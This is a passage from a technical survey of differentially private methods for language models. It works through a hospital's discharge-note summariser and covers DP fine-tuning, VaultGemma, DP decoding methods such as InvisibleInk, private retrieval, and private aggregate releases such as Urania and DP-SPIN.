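| GPT-3, LoRA | Chat dialogues (14,732) | ROUGE-1 | 53.8 | 48.5 at ε = 4; 48.0 at ε = 1; 42.0 at ε = 0.25 |
| GPT-2 | Product meetings (690) | ROUGE-1 | 27.5 | 27.7 at ε = 8 |
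| T5-large | News articles (204,045) | ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 19.4 at ε = 8 |
| T5-large | Biomedical papers (119,924) | ROUGE-L | 18.1 | 15.1 at ε = 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | US bills | ROUGE-1 | 49.3 | 48.8 at ε = 9; 48.3 at ε = 2 |

The GPT-3 result is the most encouraging for small datasets. At ε = 1, GPT-3 beat GPT-2-xl trained without privacy. However, GPT-3 scored 42.1 without further training when its prompt contained four example summaries. Private training at ε = 0.25 did no better than this prompt, though the examples in it would also need protection.

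T5 lost 39% of its score on news articles at ε = 8, while Llama lost 1% on bills at ε = 9. The tasks and models differ, but the most likely cause of the gap is batch size. Ngong and colleagues trained T5 in batches of four, so the noise in each update was averaged over only four examples. They checked 50 summaries per model by hand and found grammar errors in 70% of the private model's news summaries, against 2% without DP. On the biomedical papers, 92% of the private model's summaries had a spelling mistake.

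A three-stage method repaired much of this without using the private data again. It first trains the model on artificial examples made by a small public model, then applies DP-SGD, and finally trains the private model on a filtered selection of its own outputs. The last stage is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget. On the biomedical papers, the share of summaries with spelling mistakes fell from 92% to 10%, the same as without DP, and ROUGE-L rose to 16.1. On news, ROUGE-L fell a little further, to 17.7, although GPT-4 as a judge mostly preferred the new summaries.

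Bills are public documents, and Llama's pretraining data may well have included many of them. Ullah and colleagues give no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much of the Llama result comes from fine-tuning with DP and how much from pretraining.

Lee and Søgaard found that DP improved scores on meetings in several cases, mostly when they tested a model on a kind of meeting it had not trained on. This is probably because the noise stopped the models from memorising a few hundred training examples. But none of their models wrote usable minutes. One DP-trained model's summary of a discussion about solar panels concludes "so it would cost less than the cost". Their best scores come from a LoRA version whose listed settings are a clipping length of zero and a standard optimiser without DP. If the list is right, that version had no privacy guarantee, so the table leaves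 it out. Like Ngong and colleagues, they also set δ to 1/(2N), where N is the number of training examples. This is far too large by the usual standard, so the formal guarantee is weak.

*Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023) reports a less favourable result for chat dialogues. ROUGE-L fell from 37.4 without DP to 32.3 at ε = 100 and 27.3 at ε = 8. A membership inference attack that had some success against the model trained without DP did no better than chance at ε = 8. Penalising large parameter values instead of using DP brought the attack almost as close to chance and kept ROUGE-L at 29.1, but this method provides no privacy guarantee.

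Instead of training a model, a hospital might put its examples in the prompt of a commercial model and apply DP to the output. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) compared the two approaches on several tasks, including the same chat dialogues, and concluded that privately training an open model was preferable.

These scores all measure overlap with a reference summary, which is a poor indicator of whether a summary is true. DP-trained models also tend to produce more false statements, which matter more in summaries of drug doses than in summaries of meetings.

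### Clinical notes and radiology reports

Nobody seems to have published scores for a DP-trained summariser of clinical notes or radiology reports. The biomedical papers in the table are the closest in subject, but they are edited research texts rather than hurried notes about patients.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) is a closer comparison because it trains a model to answer patients' questions. It applies DP in two stages, first when the model learns from example answers and then when it learns from people's preferences between answers. The experiments use total budgets of ε = 1 to 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and compare the two-stage model with a one-stage model at the same total. A hospital that wanted to use doctors' ratings to improve its summariser would face the same choice between one stage and two, because the ratings stage would have to share the privacy budget with the first.

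Other medical studies train models to classify text rather than write it. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* uses DP with LoRA to train a model that labels the abnormalities mentioned in radiology reports. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) trains models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Its results suggest that LoRA does not prevent memorisation by itself, even though it trains few parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a membership inference attack scored 0.57 on a LoRA model without DP and between 0.49 and 0.51 on the models with DP.

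Success at such tasks is weak evidence that a model can write good summaries, because assigning a code takes only one choice from a fixed list. Writing a summary takes hundreds of choices in a row, and noise can cause an error in any of them.

### VaultGemma

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, usually without DP. Google trained VaultGemma with DP from the start. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on the 13-trillion-token collection used for the earlier Gemma 2. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with DP throughout.

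The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of protected items. Here δ is roughly equal to that value, because 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences.

The choice of unit matters more. The program that prepared the data split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By group privacy, the guarantee for a page that fits in one sequence and appears seven times is ε = 14. In a post about the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They would prefer a guarantee per person where the data shows who wrote what. Hospital staff often copy paragraphs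 from one note into the next, so a guarantee per sequence would protect patients less than its ε implies.

Tests for memorisation are consistent with this. Google's team prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and never got the next 50 back. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the comparable Gemma 2 model. Nobody outside Google can confirm that VaultGemma was trained on those passages, but the result wouldn't contradict the guarantee if it was.

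The price in ability is steep. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (no DP) | GPT-2 1.5B (no DP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-e) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
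| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google's researchers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from DP. Still, one would expect DP to hurt recall of trivia most, since many such facts appear in only a few places in the training data.

### The scaling laws behind it

Google's team had to decide how to allocate its computing budget before training began, and the usual rules for this don't work under DP. McKenna and colleagues worked out new rules by training BERT models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and recording how prediction error fell during training. They used these runs to build a function that predicts the error from model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.

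To plan a new model, a team fixes its computing budget, ε and number of records. It lists every combination of model size, batch size and number of steps that the computing budget allows. An accountant program calculates the noise-batch ratio for each combination, and the function then predicts which one will give the lowest error.

The best model under DP is usually at least ten times smaller than without it, and the computing power saved goes into bigger batches. A well-chosen configuration can use 5 to 100 times less computing power than a standard one with similar privacy and accuracy. The laws also show that, beyond a certain point, extra computing power barely reduces the error unless the team also accepts a larger ε or finds more data.

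The VaultGemma team followed this advice, training with batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. It shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to reduce the compute that such large batches required. The model's final error was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the method carries over from BERT to a larger model of a different type. However, the laws describe training from scratch, so a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on 10,000 notes can apply only their general lesson about batches.

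### The note in the prompt

Differentially private training does not protect the note in the prompt. Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its summariser at ε = 1, and a new patient, Mrs Okafor, goes home after treatment for sickle cell disease. The model can include her name and diagnosis in the doctor's summary, or in a note meant to be anonymised for a software supplier, without breaking the privacy guarantee. Buyers of a summarising product labelled "differentially private" should ask whose records the guarantee covers.

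Mrs Okafor's note may later become a training record. If the hospital retrains the model next year on the old and new notes together, again at ε = 1, she gets a guarantee of ε = 1 for her note's use in training. The patients in the first 10,000 will have been through two rounds of training, so their total will be ε = 2.

### Is public pre-training data really public?

Almost every result in this section except VaultGemma's depends on a model that was first trained on much of the web without DP. This is usually justified on the grounds that the web is public, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues objected in 2024, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues take up their argument. Web text includes leaked files, old forum posts and personal details that people never expected a model to repeat. DP fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised, so calling the result "private" creates a false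 sense of security. The danger is greatest for open models, because an attacker can examine their parameters directly. A similar warning accompanies the GPT-3 experiment by He and colleagues, who advise against deploying such a model without a careful privacy audit and recommend starting from models trained on carefully chosen text.

Researchers disagree about whether the privacy guarantee holds when the same text appears in both stages. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues write in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) that overlap would invalidate the guarantee and inflate the scores. They therefore took a model whose pre-training data ends in 2020 and tested it on Wikipedia articles written later. Ngong and colleagues hold that the guarantee is valid whatever the pre-training data contains.

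Ngong and colleagues are right about the mathematics. The guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs from the same starting model, one with a given note and one without, and it holds whatever data the starting model was trained on. But if the pre-training data also included the note, both runs start from a model that may already have memorised it. The bound still holds in that case, but it is of no use to the patient. Ngong and colleagues also searched T5's pre-training data for copies of 100 examples from each of their datasets and found no complete ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the true share could still be about 3%, or some 6,000 of the news articles.

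The objection matters less for the hospital because its discharge notes were presumably never on the web, so DP fine-tuning gives its own patients real protection. The people at risk are others whose details the base model learned in pre-training. The hospital's notes also differ from web text more than news articles or bills do, so it should expect less help from pre-training than the benchmark scores suggest.

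One way to protect both groups is to give each stage its own guarantee. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) does this for medical images. One of its models has a guarantee of ε = 7.93 for each chest X-ray in the pre-training collection and a separate guarantee for each X-ray used in fine-tuning. For someone with images in both sets, the privacy losses from the two stages would add up.

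For text, VaultGemma can serve as the first stage, and Google's model card *vaultgemma 1b* suggests fine-tuning it on sensitive data in fields such as healthcare. But the model accepts at most 1,024 tokens of input, which many discharge notes exceed, and its test scores are close to those of a model from 2019. A hospital that needs accurate summaries today will probably choose an ordinary base model and accept that the privacy guarantee covers only the hospital's own training notes.

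## How can a model write from private records one token at a time?

DP training doesn't protect the notes in a prompt, and a themes report is based on the content of those notes. DP inference protects them by controlling how a model chooses each token. The hospital can use a ready-made model without training it.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private text, describes the usual pattern. The curator spreads the records across many parallel prompts and combines their predictions under differential privacy for every new token. For the hospital's report, the steps could look like this.

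1. The program takes 250 notes and makes 250 prompts. Each prompt contains one note and the same request, for instance to describe why patients like this one come back to hospital.
2. The model reads each prompt, followed by the report so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit).
3. The program clips the scores so that each one lies between −c and c.
4. It averages the 250 scores for each token.
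5. It draws one token at random, favouring tokens with high averages, and adds it to the report.
6. It goes back to step 2 until the report is complete.

Suppose c = 10 and one of the 250 notes concerns sickle cell disease. When the report is about to name a condition, "sickle" might score 10 in that note's prompt and −10 in the other 249. Its average would be −9.92, making it only 8% more likely than a word that scores −10 everywhere. If half of the notes concerned sickle cell disease, the average would be 0, and "sickle" would be about 22,000 times as likely as that other word. The report can therefore include common themes but will almost never include a diagnosis that only one patient has.

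### What one token costs

Language models normally turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives token i a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/τ), where zᵢ is the token's score and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of token more random.

The exponential mechanism has the same form, with ε × score / 2Δ as the exponent. With s notes, one extra note can move an average score by at most c/s, so the sensitivity Δ is c/s. Setting the two exponents equal gives ε = 2c/(sτ) for each token. The model's usual random sampling therefore provides the privacy, as long as clipping bounds each note's effect on the scores. Amin, Bie and colleagues built their method on this equivalence in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024). *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) also relies on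 it, but sums the scores instead of averaging them.

In zCDP terms the exponential mechanism costs only ρ = ε²/8, a quarter of the general maximum, because the privacy losses of its possible outputs all lie within a range of width ε, rather than anywhere between −ε and ε. The cost of one token is therefore

ρ = ½ × (c/(sτ))².

With c = 10, τ = 1 and 250 notes, each token adds ρ = 0.0008 to the privacy loss. A 500-token report has a total ρ of 0.4, which converts to ε = 5.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding up the 500 separate εs would give 40. With 25 notes, each note has ten times as much influence on the average, so the report's ρ rises a hundredfold to 40 and its ε rises to 87.

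| Notes | Clip bound c | Most that adding one note can move a score | ε for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.4 | 87 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 5.1 |

Reducing c to 1 restores the guarantee for 25 notes but fills the text with nonsense. All scores then lie between −1 and 1, so the best token is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as any nonsensical one. A vocabulary contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them make no sense at any given point in a sentence.

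Computing time is the other expense. With 250 prompts, a 500-token report takes 125,000 next-token predictions instead of 500.

### Which neighbouring datasets the figure assumes

The ε of 5.1 holds when neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one note, under two conditions. First, the program must divide by a number fixed in advance, such as 250, even if the batch holds 243 notes or 260. Otherwise one extra note would change the weight of all the others. Second, the batch a note joins must depend on that note alone. For example, the program can pick the batch using a number computed from the note's text.

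Amin and colleagues prove their guarantee under these conditions, but their software shuffled the records and cut them into equal-sized batches. They disclose this in a checklist at the end of the paper. They also set δ to one over the number of records, which is weak by the usual standard, and their ε doesn't cover the runs they used to choose settings.

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, point out that the proof doesn't apply to the batches in those experiments. They analyse equal batches by blanking a note instead of removing it. If a blank note counts as a score of zero for every token, the sensitivity is still c/s and ε is still 5.1. But a real model makes definite predictions even from a prompt with no note. If those predictions are used instead of zeros, the sensitivity is 2c/s, ρ is four times as large, and ε for the same report is 11.0. Replacing one patient's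 note with another's also gives ε = 11.0.

A hospital could avoid the problem by assigning notes to batches as the proof requires. If it uses equal batches, it should quote the higher figure.

### Free tokens

Earlier methods could produce fewer than ten short texts at a reasonable ε, partly because they drew a new random sample of records for every token, so the model had to reprocess its prompts each time. Amin and colleagues use one fixed batch for a whole text, and no record belongs to more than one batch. The hospital could split its 10,000 notes into about 40 batches and generate one text from each. The guarantee for each note would still be ε = 5.1 because each note affects only one text. Another model could then merge the texts into one report as post-processing.

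Amin and colleagues also avoid privacy loss on predictable tokens. For example, a model can predict "hospital" after "the patient was discharged from" without reading 250 notes. Their program runs an additional public prompt, which contains no private records, and compares its prediction with the average prediction from the private prompts. If the two are close, the program samples the next token from the public prediction.

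That comparison uses private data, so it needs noise too. The program uses the sparse vector technique, which adds noise to both the measured distance and the threshold. The technique uses privacy budget only when the distance exceeds the threshold, however many comparisons came before. With one of the paper's noise settings and 250 notes, the check doubles the ρ for each private token from 0.0008 to 0.0016. If only 100 of the 500 tokens need the notes, the total ρ is 0.16 and ε falls from 5.1 to 3.1. If more than half of them do, the check uses more budget than it saves.

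In the experiments, a small Gemma model wrote imitations of the private records, rather than reports, for use in training or prompting other models. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of the tokens had to be private. For film records in a fixed computer format, at ε = 1 and one of the temperatures tested, free tokens raised the share of outputs with valid syntax from 81% to 96%. They also raised the number of records produced under the same privacy budget from 94 to 893.

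An older GPT-3 model sorted a test set of news articles into four topics with 25% accuracy when its prompt contained no examples, 85% with 64 real articles, and 79% with 64 artificial ones made at ε = 1.

DP training did better than DP inference when there were plenty of records, but worse on a set of 1,024 news articles. On that set, 16 examples from DP inference gave 80% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 68% for examples from a DP-trained model. Training has to protect the records in everything the model might write, while DP inference has to protect them only in the text it produces. DP inference is therefore the more promising choice for an organisation with a thousand records that needs a few pages of text.

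### Grouping similar records

A random batch of discharge notes mixes births, hip operations and heart attacks. Averaging the predictions for such a batch tends to produce bland text that resembles none of the notes. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues therefore put similar records in the same batch (*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, 2025).

Grouping private records can itself leak information, and standard private clustering worked badly. One such method, set to produce 500 groups, produced fewer than ten usable ones. The researchers instead computed 1,000 group centres from public text based on Wikipedia and assigned each private record to the nearest centre. They then took a noisy count of the records in each group, kept the 60 or 80 most popular centres and reassigned all the records to those. The choice of centres depends on the private data only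 through this count, which uses ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget.

They also tried using the median score instead of the average. If a token's score is almost the same for nearly all the notes in a batch, adding one more note hardly changes the median.

The table shows how closely the artificial texts resembled the real ones at ε = 10, as measured by MAUVE, which compares two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 100.

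| Version | News articles (AGNews) | Yelp reviews | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 15.6 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| Different model version and prompt, with two examples per prompt | 63.3 | 41.5 | 61.3 |
| The same, with clustering | 69.2 | 44.9 | 71.6 |
| The same, with clustering and the median | 71.3 | 46.0 | 68.1 |
| Real text compared with real text | 87.2 | 87.4 | 86.3 |

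Most of the gain came from changes unrelated to privacy. The 2024 method used a Gemma model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, but the plain pre-trained version imitated the records much better. Clustering then added 3 to 10 points.

The median row reports a low ε, 2.3 to 5.1, but the program calculates it after generating the text, from the records and the text together, so a different set of records could have produced a larger value. A hospital therefore can't promise this ε to patients beforehand, and the value itself may reveal something about the notes. The clustered average has an ordinary guarantee and scored about as well, so it is the safer choice, though these experiments also used equal batches.

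Every version needed 64 parallel prompts at ε = 10 and 256 at ε = 3. The computation needed to generate each text grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

### Clipping only what a note adds

A model's scores mostly reflect its general knowledge of grammar, style and medicine. Clipping whole scores uses privacy budget to protect knowledge the model has without reading any note. InvisibleInk runs one extra public prompt, with no note in it, and clips only the difference between each note's scores and the public scores. It then averages the clipped differences and adds them to the public scores.

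The differences are small. On hospital discharge summaries, a clip bound of about 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while clipping whole scores required a bound of about 8. The privacy-loss formula is the same as before, so 25 notes with a clip bound of 1 and a temperature of 1 give ε = 5.1 for 500 tokens. The text now remains readable because the public scores already rule out most nonsense. The same ε holds if neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one note with a blank, since a blank note's difference from the public prompt is exactly zero. It would still rise to 11.0 if they differed by the replacement of one note with another.

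Ordinary text generators avoid nonsense by choosing only among the k tokens with the highest scores, where k might be 100. Basing this list on private scores would break differential privacy, because one note could push a token onto the list and change its probability from zero to something positive. InvisibleInk builds the list from public scores alone, then lowers the threshold just enough to include every token that any single note's clipped scores could lift into the top k. This adds about ten tokens and uses no privacy budget.

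Vinod and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-IV-Note, a research collection of de-identified discharge summaries. A small language model, TinyLlama, wrote 1,000 artificial summaries of up to 500 tokens each. The metric is again MAUVE, but the scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Method | Notes per summary | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
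| InvisibleInk | 31 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| 2024 method | 63 | no text | no text | 68.9 |
| 2024 method | 127 | no text | 69.5 | 70.1 |

InvisibleInk did better with 7 notes than the 2024 method did with 127, even though the comparison favored the older method by assuming half its true sensitivity. With 7 notes, InvisibleInk needs eight predictions per token, one for each note and one for the public prompt. The 2024 method with 127 notes needs 16 times as many. Where the table shows "no text", the check for free tokens had used up the whole budget.

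TinyLlama scored 68.6 when it wrote discharge summaries without being given any notes. At ε = 1, giving it seven notes did not raise the score, and giving it 31 raised the score by less than the margin of error. The best result in the table is only about six points above the score without notes. Most of the apparent quality therefore comes from what the model had already learned about discharge summaries.

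With a very small privacy budget, InvisibleInk writes almost exactly what the model would have written without the notes. Vinod and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the 2024 method produces gibberish or nothing in the same situation. But gibberish is easy to notice, whereas a hospital could publish a fluent report that uses almost nothing from its own patients' notes, and its managers might act on it.

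Using fewer notes per text helps small archives most. The researchers also used a set of 1,013 court cases, which would yield at most eight artificial texts in batches of 127 but yields 144 in batches of 7. However, a text based on seven notes describes very few patients, so the hospital would have to merge many such texts to produce a themes report.

### Private examples of how to write

The doctor's summary covers one patient, but the hospital may want to show the model how its doctors write by including other patients' notes and their summaries in the prompt. Putting examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

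Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a private version of this on chat dialogues, the same collection that He and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-3. To avoid adding to the privacy loss with every token, they voted on keywords rather than whole summaries, because two prompts rarely produce exactly the same text.

For each new dialogue, the program draws a random sample of the private examples and divides them among 100 prompts, four in each. GPT-3 writes one summary of the dialogue from each prompt. The program counts how many summaries contain each word and uses a form of the exponential mechanism to select the most common words. GPT-3 then writes the final summary with these keywords in its prompt. Because each private example affects only one of the 100 summaries, it can change each word's count by at most 1.

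On ROUGE-1, GPT-3 scored 35.3 with no examples and 43.3 with four unprotected ones. The keyword method scored 40.0 at ε = 1 and 41.2 at ε = 8, so it kept more than half of the improvement from the examples even under the strict guarantee of ε = 1. Another version averaged numerical representations of the 100 summaries, added noise, and picked the closest match from summaries written without examples. It scored 38.2 at ε = 1.

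The guarantee covers the example dialogues but not the dialogue the model is summarising. The keyword method takes its candidate words from that dialogue and treats them as public. This suits the doctor's summary, but using the method for the disguised note would be a serious mistake.

Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, reduce the number of examples to between 5 and 50. They run one prompt per example, add up the clipped log-probabilities and sample with the exponential mechanism. Across five datasets, accuracy averaged more than 30 percentage points higher than with earlier private methods. The tasks covered text classification, maths problems and questions about images, but not summaries.

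So few examples can work because the answers are short. Suppose eight examples all favour one token and count against another. If the answer is a single token and the budget is ε = 5, the first token can be hundreds of millions of times as likely as the second. If the same budget has to cover 500 tokens at δ = 10⁻⁶, the paper's formula gives each token an ε of only about 0.037. The first token is then at most 16% more likely than the second, and the text would be almost random.

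### Answering one question from private records

A hospital manager may want an answer to a specific question rather than a full report. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and puts them in the model's prompt. Koga, Wu and colleagues used voting to make RAG private in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024).

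One program finds the most relevant documents and divides them at random into separate groups. The model proposes a next token for each group, and a differentially private mechanism selects a token with many votes. Removing one document from the collection may bring another into the search results, but that still changes only one group and so only one vote.

The privacy budget can run out in the middle of a sentence. Asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the system wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and stopped before "novel", because it had used most of the budget on words already in the question. A second version therefore compares the votes with the token that the model would choose without any documents, and uses budget only when they differ. This is the same idea as the free tokens of Amin and colleagues. At a total ε of about 10, this version gave better answers than a model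 without documents. That ε is for one question, and further questions about the same records add to it.

In *RAG with Differential Privacy*, Grislain (2024) uses the exponential mechanism to choose a relevance threshold for retrieving documents, then gives each document above it a separate prompt. Adding a document therefore never removes another from the selection. He tested the system on about 5,000 artificial medical records with invented diseases, so that the model couldn't know the answers in advance.

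At ε of about 5, accuracy became reasonable only for diseases that appeared in at least 100 records. A private system should behave this way, since an answer that depends on a handful of patients would expose them, but this also makes such a system useless for questions about rare conditions. The formal guarantee is also weak, because Grislain's δ of 0.001 is five times 1/n, where n is the number of records.

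### Access to the model's scores

Averaging scores requires access to the model's score for every token in its vocabulary, which many commercial services don't provide. When Amin and colleagues tried to repeat an earlier experiment that used the 100 most likely tokens at each step, OpenAI's service no longer provided more than five. Wu and colleagues' keyword method avoids this problem because it needs only finished summaries.

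For the other methods, the hospital would have to run an open model such as Llama or DeepSeek on computers it controls. This is sensible anyway, since sending 250 prompts to an outside company would give that company 250 complete notes.

No choice of model helps with the disguised note, because there is only one record and nothing to average it with. DP-Fusion, a related method for single documents, instead protects marked passages within the record.

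## Can private statistics or synthetic records replace the originals?

DP inference uses privacy budget for almost every word that depends on the notes. The hospital could instead use its whole budget before any writing begins, by computing something small from the 10,000 notes, such as a table of noisy counts or a set of artificial notes, and releasing only that under differential privacy. Any language model could then write from the release, at any length and as often as the hospital likes, without using more of the budget, because its text is post-processing. An agent could also reuse the release in many tasks for the same reason.

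The hospital still has to process its notes with software it trusts to make the release. The bigger drawback is that the final text can contain only what was in the release, plus whatever the writing model makes up.

### How Urania groups conversations

Urania, the Google system for summarising chatbot conversations, follows the same outline as Anthropic's Clio but replaces the informal safeguards with DP mechanisms.

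1. A language model writes a one-sentence summary of each conversation, and a program converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A DP version of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, chooses a set of cluster centres. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, but the system never releases which conversation went where.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
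4. A language model takes a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. Another model writes a short title and a two-sentence description of each cluster from its keywords alone.

One conversation can change five keyword counts, so the noise in step 4 has a scale of 5/ε. If this step gets ε = 1, each noisy count is within about 15 of the true count 95% of the time. A keyword that fits only three conversations in a cluster can't stand out from that much noise. Each conversation belongs to just one cluster, so all the keyword counts together use a single ε, however many clusters there are. This rule is called parallel composition.

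The three εs in Urania's guarantee don't include the privacy loss from building the keyword list, because Liu and colleagues take the list as given in their proof. In most of the experiments, though, the list came from the private conversations. The program collected candidate words and kept those that passed a noisy test of how many conversations contained them. This step uses another ε of 1, which the table adds to the other three. Topic overlap is the share of topics in the summaries of a similar system without DP that also appear in Urania's summaries.

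| Label in the paper | Clustering | Keyword counts | Cluster sizes | Keyword list | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |
| No privacy | – | – | – | – | no limit | 0.907 |

The "high privacy" setting has a total ε of 5, which still allows someone's suspicion to rise from 50% to 99.3%. Urania therefore loses nearly all of its topic overlap before it reaches a guarantee that most people would call strong.

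Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest, and some of the noisy centres are so far from any real conversation that their clusters are empty. Between the loosest setting and the next one in the table, the number of clusters falls by only 11%, to about 3,300, but topic overlap falls by 36%. Certain kinds of conversation may be disappearing first, though the experiment can't show which.

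These figures come from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The hospital has one-hundredth as many notes but would need the same amount of noise at the same ε, so it should expect fewer usable clusters.

A better keyword list helps a little. At the "low privacy" setting, overlap was 0.461 with a list based on word frequencies and 0.589 with one proposed by a language model. A list made from a different, public set of conversations gave 0.514 and used no privacy budget, which reduces the total budget from 14 to 13.

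Liu and colleagues also ran a simple leak test at ε = 21. They hid one medical conversation among 99 others in half of the runs and tried to detect its presence from the summaries. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the system without DP, where 0.5 is random guessing. With 200 runs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Why a judge model preferred the private summaries

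A language model acting as judge read individual conversations along with the private and non-private descriptions of their clusters. It chose the private description in 62–70% of comparisons. When it scored the descriptions separately from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4, with the private ones slightly higher.

The scores are low because the judge rated how well each description summarised a single conversation, while a cluster in the non-private system covers about 150, too many for a short label to fit each one closely. In the head-to-head comparison, the judge had to pick a winner even when both descriptions were poor. Its instructions also listed coverage of important topics as a criterion, which may favour broad labels.

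The paper's examples support this reading. One user asked how to extract the last character of a file and convert it to hexadecimal. The non-private label was "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", while the private one was "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Another user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and the private label was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because the keyword list had no word for Russian. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would mind this vagueness more than the judge did, but they didn't test this with people.

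A second measure has a similar flaw. It matches each private summary to the closest non-private one and averages their similarity in meaning, so a few hundred vague summaries can score well even when most topics are missing. The average was 0.774 at the strictest privacy setting and 0.759 with no noise, so topic overlap is the more reliable measure.

### Fixed concepts and noisy totals

Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN (September 2026), uses a list of concepts instead of clusters. The curator writes the list before processing the protected records. For the hospital, the concepts might be falls, wound infections and medication errors. Razeghi built his lists from separate records that the guarantee doesn't cover. The lists contained 200 kinds of complaint for a US consumer finance database, 46 phrases such as "sensitive skin" for Amazon beauty reviews, and 100 phrases for Yelp restaurant reviews.

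A program compares each record with the concepts and divides a total weight of at most 1 among the three that fit best. A discharge note might give 0.5 to falls, 0.3 to fractures and 0.2 to dizziness. The program adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise to every total, and releases the ten concepts with the largest noisy totals, along with those totals. This release, called the semantic plan, is the only information from the records that the writing model receives.

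One record can change the totals by at most 1 combined, so they need little noise. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that all 200 totals are within 8.3 of their true values. For a theme with a total of 300, an error of 8.3 is less than 3%. In the experiments, the ten released concepts kept most of the weight of the true top ten, although a concept near tenth place could easily swap with its neighbour. Another version first picks ten concepts with the exponential mechanism and then adds noise to their totals. It lost more weight at small ε because choosing the concepts used part of the privacy budget.

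### Protecting a patient with many notes

DP-SPIN can protect people rather than records by clipping each person's total contribution. If z is the person's list of totals, |z| is their sum and B is the maximum contribution, the program replaces z with

z × B / max(B, |z|).

Suppose a patient has five notes with a total weight of 5. If B = 1, the program multiplies each weight by 1/5. If B = 2, it multiplies each by 2/5, which keeps more of the notes' content but doubles the noise for everyone, because the noise must hide a contribution of 2. The patient's guarantee is the ε that the hospital chose in both cases.

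The method requires an identifier that links each person's records. The complaints database has none, so Razeghi tested clipping only on the two review collections. At ε = 1 and B = 1, the summaries scored about as well as those with a per-review guarantee. This was a fairly easy test because most of the reviewers had written only one review, so clipping at 1 didn't change their weights. Clipping would affect hospital patients with chronic illnesses more, because they return repeatedly and have many records.

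### Consistency with the release and truth about the records

A text written from a private release is private, but it may not be accurate. A model that receives ten concepts and their totals can add an eleventh concept or reverse a comparison. DP-SPIN therefore passes the text through a verifier, a program with fixed rules that reads only the text and the plan.

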